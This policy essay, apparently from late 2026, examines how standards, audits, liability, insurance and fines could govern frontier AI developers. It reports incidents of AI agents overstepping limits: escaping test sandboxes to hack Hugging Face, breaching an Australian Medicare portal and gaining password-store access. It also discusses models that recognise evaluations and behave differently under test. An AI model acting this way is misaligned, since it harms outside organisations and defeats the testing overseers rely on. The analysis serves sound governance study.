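If a model has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. With fewer trials, testers can miss even frequent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cyber test by AISI and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the model once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times would still have had a 10% chance.

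The main trouble with the clause is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests, when their software detected the test and reduced pollution until it ended. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour, but a model might learn it without anyone intending it to. Researchers increasingly find signs that models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. When AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the research timeline. The experiment did not measure whether the agent would then behave better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

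Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulation. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, its models gained access to real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. A standard could require the test environment to be realistic, but nobody has an objective measure of whether a model takes it to be real. Without one, two laboratories could run the same 3,000 tasks, get the same perfect score and still not know how the model behaves outside the test.

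The best outside evidence on this risk comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July, catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the company's argument than about the models.

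An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also gets weaker with each new model. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). It still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on general trends and information from Anthropic.

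### Rules for the company instead

If testing cannot show whether a model is safe, a standard can regulate what the developer does. The European code of practice and American state laws mostly do this, through frameworks, outside assessors and incident reports. Such requirements are much easier to verify.

They also catch real problems. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling files for METR, an outside organization. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

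The episode also shows a weakness in reporting duties. The European code's deadlines run from when a company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that never searches its transcripts may never have anything to report. A standard could correct this by requiring companies to search the transcripts of every test in which the model might have had internet access. This requirement would apply to the firm rather than the model, but an auditor could verify it, and it would probably do more good than another provision on risk culture.

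Thresholds that a company sets for itself are harder to enforce. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. If an assessor with that much access can only call the crossing "plausible", an inspector would find it very difficult to prove that a company had ignored its own threshold.

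A company could publish a good framework, hire an assessor, report every incident it noticed, keep accurate records and still release a dangerous model. Its thresholds might be too high, or the model might misbehave only in situations that nobody had thought to test.

### Two failures of checking

PIP, a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and the German company TÜV Rheinland did so. PIP then filled many implants with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that period they never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown how little approved silicone it was buying, or had the implants examined.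 French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A German court had already rejected one victim's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples.

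The PIP case does not prove that quality systems are useless, because PIP deceived its auditors. But the auditors' certificate covered PIP's procedures, and the danger came from the gel. A standard like EN 18286 has the same limit, and an AI auditor who reads a developer's test reports without running any tests is in much the same position as TÜV.

The Boeing 737 MAX failed in a different way. Its MCAS software could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Important FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. Boeing later admitted that two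 of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training crews needed.

A congressional committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA and answered a 2016 internal survey had experienced undue pressure. They had technical knowledge that outside auditors often lack, but they worked for the company they were checking. The FAA had the power to stop the aircraft but not enough information to use that power. An assessor of AI models needs both the power to stop a release and the information to use it, especially about late changes, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release.

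### Assessors inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received it, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

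Anthropic's new terms are better than those for the October review, when it could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither. For the November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the missing material. This right matters because readers who know that some of the evidence is hidden can discount a conclusion, though they still cannot check it. In October, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left out of its public report.

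*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The objection about closeness is fair but probably overstated, given METR's record. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in October and questioned its threshold in November. In May it had concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version, according to METR (2026). A captured assessor would be unlikely to publish all three. METR's lack of authority is a much stronger objection. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only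 publish, and only while the company gives it access. The audits that Illinois will require should at least stop large developers there from doing without auditors.

### The case that it can be done

People who build the tests are more hopeful than these problems might suggest. AISI announced in October 2026 that it would work with industry on technical best practice for frontier developers, starting with the practices it considers most urgent. It has also released tools that address some of the difficulties above, including one that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. In July an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul to continue its work on common evaluation practice. A standards committee could build on this work, as EN 18286 built on older quality standards.

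*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and uses bias in language models as its case study. It concludes that bodies such as ISO should write general standards for well-established problems and form partnerships with newer, faster organisations that write the detailed specifications. Bias differs from hacking in many ways, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about frontier risks, but the same division of labour would suit cyber tests well. The standard would say that a provider must test for network attacks, how many runs it needs and what follows if an attack succeeds, and a body like AISI would supply the networks.

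The European preference for dated references makes this harder, because if AISI replaced a network, the Commission would have to cite a new edition of the standard before the replacement counted. One way round this is to describe the test without naming it:

> In addition to the networks in Annex A, the provider shall use at least one network that no model released more than six months earlier has taken over.

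A provider testing a model today could use Zero Energy under this clause but not The Last Ones. Zero Energy would stop qualifying in the spring of 2027, six months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, even if nobody amended the text.

The clause would need an independent body to decide which networks qualify. Otherwise a provider could build one so difficult that no model could take it over, and then cite its model's failure as evidence of safety. Somebody would also have to keep building new networks, and AISI could supply about two a year at five months each.

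## What liability can do about rare and very large harms

If nobody can write a test that shows a frontier model is safe, a legislature could leave the choice of precautions to the developer and make it pay for any harm. The developer knows its model better than a committee does. If it expects to pay for accidents, it also has a reason to prevent them, including those that no standard mentions. But this works only if the developer expects victims to sue, prove their case and collect damages.

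### A company that cannot pay

Under the Hand formula, the model company would be negligent if it skipped its $2 million test, because the test lowers the chance of a $5 billion attack on many gas networks from 0.2% to 0.1%, which reduces expected harm by $5 million. If the company could pay $5 billion in damages, it would also have a financial reason to run the test, because its expected damages would fall by the same $5 million.

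Now suppose that the company's assets and insurance total only $1 billion. It goes bankrupt after an attack whether the loss is $5 billion or $50 billion. Its expected payments are $2 million without the test and $1 million with it. The test costs $2 million and saves the company only $1 million, so the company skips it, although a court would call that careless. The test would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 billion to lose.

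Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects accidents when the party causing harm owns less than the harm may cost. Gabriel Weil applied the point to AI in Noema, arguing that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was higher.

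The largest developers can pay far more than $1 billion. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, described OpenAI as a "trillion dollar company" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, which puts a million deaths at about $13 trillion. Much of a developer's value also depends on investors' expectations for its future models, and that value could disappear after a catastrophe.

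The $1 million saving applies if the company pays after any attack, even if it ran the test. In a negligence case, a company that ran the test should owe nothing, so the test saves it the full $2 million, which equals the test's cost. Economists have often argued for this reason that negligence works better than strict liability for companies that cannot pay. The advantage disappears if a careless company pays only for the attacks the test would have prevented, because the saving is then $1 million again. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the usual view.

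### Proving what caused the harm

A homeowner whose house burns down in the attack must normally show that the test would more likely than not have prevented it. In this example the test prevents only half of all attacks, which does not meet that standard. A court that took the figures literally would reject every claim, so running the test would save the company nothing. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and some relax the burden of proof or award damages in proportion to the chance that the victim lost, though they have awarded proportional damages mostly in medical cases.

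The homeowner may not know whose model to blame. Suppose the attackers used one company's model to find a flaw and a second company's model to write the attack. Each company can argue that the attackers would have managed without its model, and the companies hold most of the records that could settle the question. In 1980 California's highest court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not tell which manufacturer's pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. A court would probably hesitate to extend that solution to two AI models with different abilities and safeguards, because they are much less alike than the pills, which were identical.

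A developer can also argue that the criminal who used its model is the one responsible. American courts often reject this argument if the crime is the very danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. The model company would have trouble with this defence because it knew that amateurs might attack gas controllers. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting is a harder case. Bot Mutiny's blog report *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. The province is in effect asking for a duty to protect strangers from a customer, which goes well beyond making a safer product.

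Proof is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker can train away the safeguards and run the model on private computers, where the developer keeps no logs. Even if investigators identify the model, the victims have to argue that the developer should not have released it, or should have made its safeguards harder to remove. A court could accept either argument, since some misuse is foreseeable. But if the developer is a small or foreign company, the victims may not be able to collect damages.

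### The agent incidents in court

The harm can also happen before a developer sells anything, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the hack on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint draws largely on technical reports by OpenAI and METR.

According to the complaint, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model without the filters that its public products have. The agents could reach only an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 July agents began using leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face. About 700 agents were involved, according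 to the complaint.

OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July would probably be the most useful fact in a negligence case, because it suggests that OpenAI knew about one escape route when it restarted them. Hugging Face has not sued. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, seemed to hint that his company was too small to take a frontier developer to court. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue also described OpenAI as a good partner, and a company in his position may lose more by suing than it could win.

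LASST therefore had to find an injury of its own. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that its staff had diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. It wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers, not damages. The suit also relies on a California law, in force since January, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, and the state's computer crime law covers only people who access a system "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's answer that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

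California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a stronger suit, because the state does not have to show a loss. He alleges that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" and misled the public about its testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it, that the company has lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and that in one case agents got administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

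Bonta wants a court order, the profits from the alleged practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted one violation for each. The order may matter more than the penalties. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Economists make the same case for liability. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

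At about 4 a.m. on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and that on 10 September it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff first read the message the next afternoon. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, so there was little loss to compensate.

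Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Bringing charges would be difficult because, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age, an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. In November, Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

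By early December none of these actions appeared to have led to a judgment or a penalty. Lawsuits often take years, so this is weak evidence of how they will end. But the cases already show that the person best placed to sue may not want to, and that a court can award little when an incident causes little measurable damage.

### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

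In the gas example, the company can pay only $1 billion of a $5 billion loss, so $4 billion would go unpaid. At a probability of 0.2%, the expected unpaid loss is $8 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of leading to a minor break-in at a single gas network, and the $2 million test would lower that to 5%. If a court awarded $80 million in punitive damages for the minor break-in, the test would save the company $4 million in expected punitive damages, on top of $1 million in expected ordinary damages. The total saving of $5 million equals the public's gain from the test and exceeds the test's cost, so the company would run it.

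An award of $80 million depends on the same uncertain probability as the Hand formula, and an expert who put that probability at 0.002% would arrive at $800,000. The award also faces a constitutional obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and this one would be 80 times the compensation if the minor break-in did $1 million of damage.

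Companies might also prevent the small harm without reducing the larger risk. Suppose a $500,000 alarm would stop attacks on single networks but not a coordinated attack on many. A company could install it and avoid up to $8 million in expected punitive damages, while the larger risk stayed the same. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked, allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity.

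Weil also concedes that his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A model that behaved well until it could do great harm would produce no near misses to punish. The Hugging Face attack, which looks like the kind of warning he has in mind, would not have led to punitive damages either, because the company it harmed did not sue.

### What insurance adds

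A legislature could instead require developers to buy insurance. Suppose the model company must buy coverage for the full $5 billion. An insurer that only wanted to cover its expected costs would charge $10 million without the test and $5 million with it. The company would save $5 million in premiums by running the test, which gives it the same incentive as if it could pay for the whole loss itself.

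That depends on the insurer being able to check whether the company ran the test. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the test saves the company nothing, compared with $1 million without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) reached the same conclusion in general terms, and warned that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of activities they should be able to carry on. Weil now combines compulsory insurance with strict liability and punitive damages, and would raise the required cover as models gain dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

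Standards could help insurers check developers' safety work. An insurer that cannot judge that work itself can ask for a result on a specified test or an auditor's report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, built its business on this idea in 2025, combining a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance. It is not clear that any insurer yet charges a frontier developer less for following a particular standard. Insurers normally learn which precautions matter from years of claims, and they have very few claims involving AI.

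Many businesses already have some insurance against AI losses without having asked for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. Insurers wrote many of those policies without AI in mind, and some have begun to exclude it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses drafted by the data company Verisk. Other insurers sell separate AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re, for example, has insured businesses since 2018 against AI that performs worse than its supplier promised.

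Very large losses are hard to insure because one faulty model may run in thousands of companies' systems. An insurer could receive thousands of claims at once and could not offset them with premiums from customers who were unaffected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a non-profit insurer owned by the frontier developers, through which they would insure each other. Investors could take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. But according to the paper, investors would first need a costly assessment of the risk, which developers understand far better than investors do.

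### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance when it opened nuclear power to private companies. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator must buy $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. If damages exceed the total, Congress has promised only to consider further action.

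*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests adapting parts of this for AI, with strict liability for certain catastrophes and the rest of the industry sharing whatever the responsible company cannot pay. Strict liability alone would not change the model company's calculation, because the company still could not pay more than $1 billion. But victims would no longer have to argue about whether the test would have prevented the attack. The paper adds that insurers would then focus on the technology rather than on legal tactics.

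If five developers with $1 billion each shared their losses, they could cover the whole $5 billion. A company that skipped the test would still lose only its own $1 billion, so its incentive to run the test would not improve. But the other four could lose $4 billion through its carelessness, which gives them a strong reason to make the test a condition of membership. Nuclear plant operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants, and their mutual insurer has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. A voluntary standard enforced this way would in practice be mandatory for members.

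A shared fund like the one under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, may be harder to arrange among AI developers. They compete more directly than electricity companies do, and would have to show each other how their models fail. Publishers of open-weight models might stay out. Critics of Price-Anderson regard its limit on liability as a subsidy, since operators do not bear the cost of the worst accidents. The Illinois immunity bill would have been more generous to companies than the nuclear law, because it limited claims without creating a fund.

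### When a weak standard makes things worse

Suppose a standard requires only a $200,000 test that lowers the chance of the large attack from 0.2% to 0.19%, and a statute makes compliance a complete defence. A company that could pay $5 billion would otherwise have run the $2 million test, which lowers the chance to 0.1%. Now it can run the cheaper test and owe nothing, so it has no financial reason to do more, and the risk stays at 0.19%.

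The $1 billion company would not have run the better test even without the statute. Under the statute, it can avoid $2 million in expected damages by spending $200,000 on the cheap test, so it runs that test and the risk falls slightly. A weak standard therefore weakens deterrence most among companies that can pay for the accidents they may cause, because liability was already working there. Victims lose in both cases, because they can no longer claim even the $1 billion.

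The effect is much smaller if compliance is only evidence, as in most American negligence cases, because the richer company still has to worry that a jury will ask why it skipped the better test. Insurers can repeat the mistake if they give a discount for a certificate that does not reduce losses. They would soon notice this from the claims if they were insuring against car accidents, but they might not find out about an event they expect once in 500 releases until it happened.

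### Penalties that need no victim

A regulator can punish a company for skipping a test, without waiting for an attack or proving what caused it. If inspectors discover one skipped test in ten, a $30 million fine would cost the company an average of $3 million per skipped test, which is more than the test costs. The company could also afford the fine.

The European maximum penalty, 3% of worldwide turnover, is high enough for this if the company's turnover is at least $1 billion. California's maximum is too low, because under SB 53 a company that breaks its published promise to run the test faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. For a single violation, it would save money by skipping the $2 million test even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity might still persuade it to run the test.

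A company cannot simply pay and carry on when a court orders it to stop an activity. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms linked to ChatGPT, claiming negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with possible penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September the state also asked the court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. A judge who granted that request would be doing a regulator's job without the staff a regulator has.

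One weakness of fines is that they only punish the omission of precautions required in advance, whereas courts can award damages for omitting a precaution that no rule mentions. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability directly addresses the core problem with frontier AI. He is more convincing about accidents that a developer can pay for. For larger ones, his approach needs compulsory insurance or punitive damages, which no legislature appears to have adopted for AI, while European regulators can already impose fines.

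Australia is also considering criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government would create an AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that refuse independent checks or do not report incidents quickly. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the harm, but they would have to show which steps were reasonable. The government's planned national AI standards, expected in 2027, would be an obvious reference for courts deciding that question.
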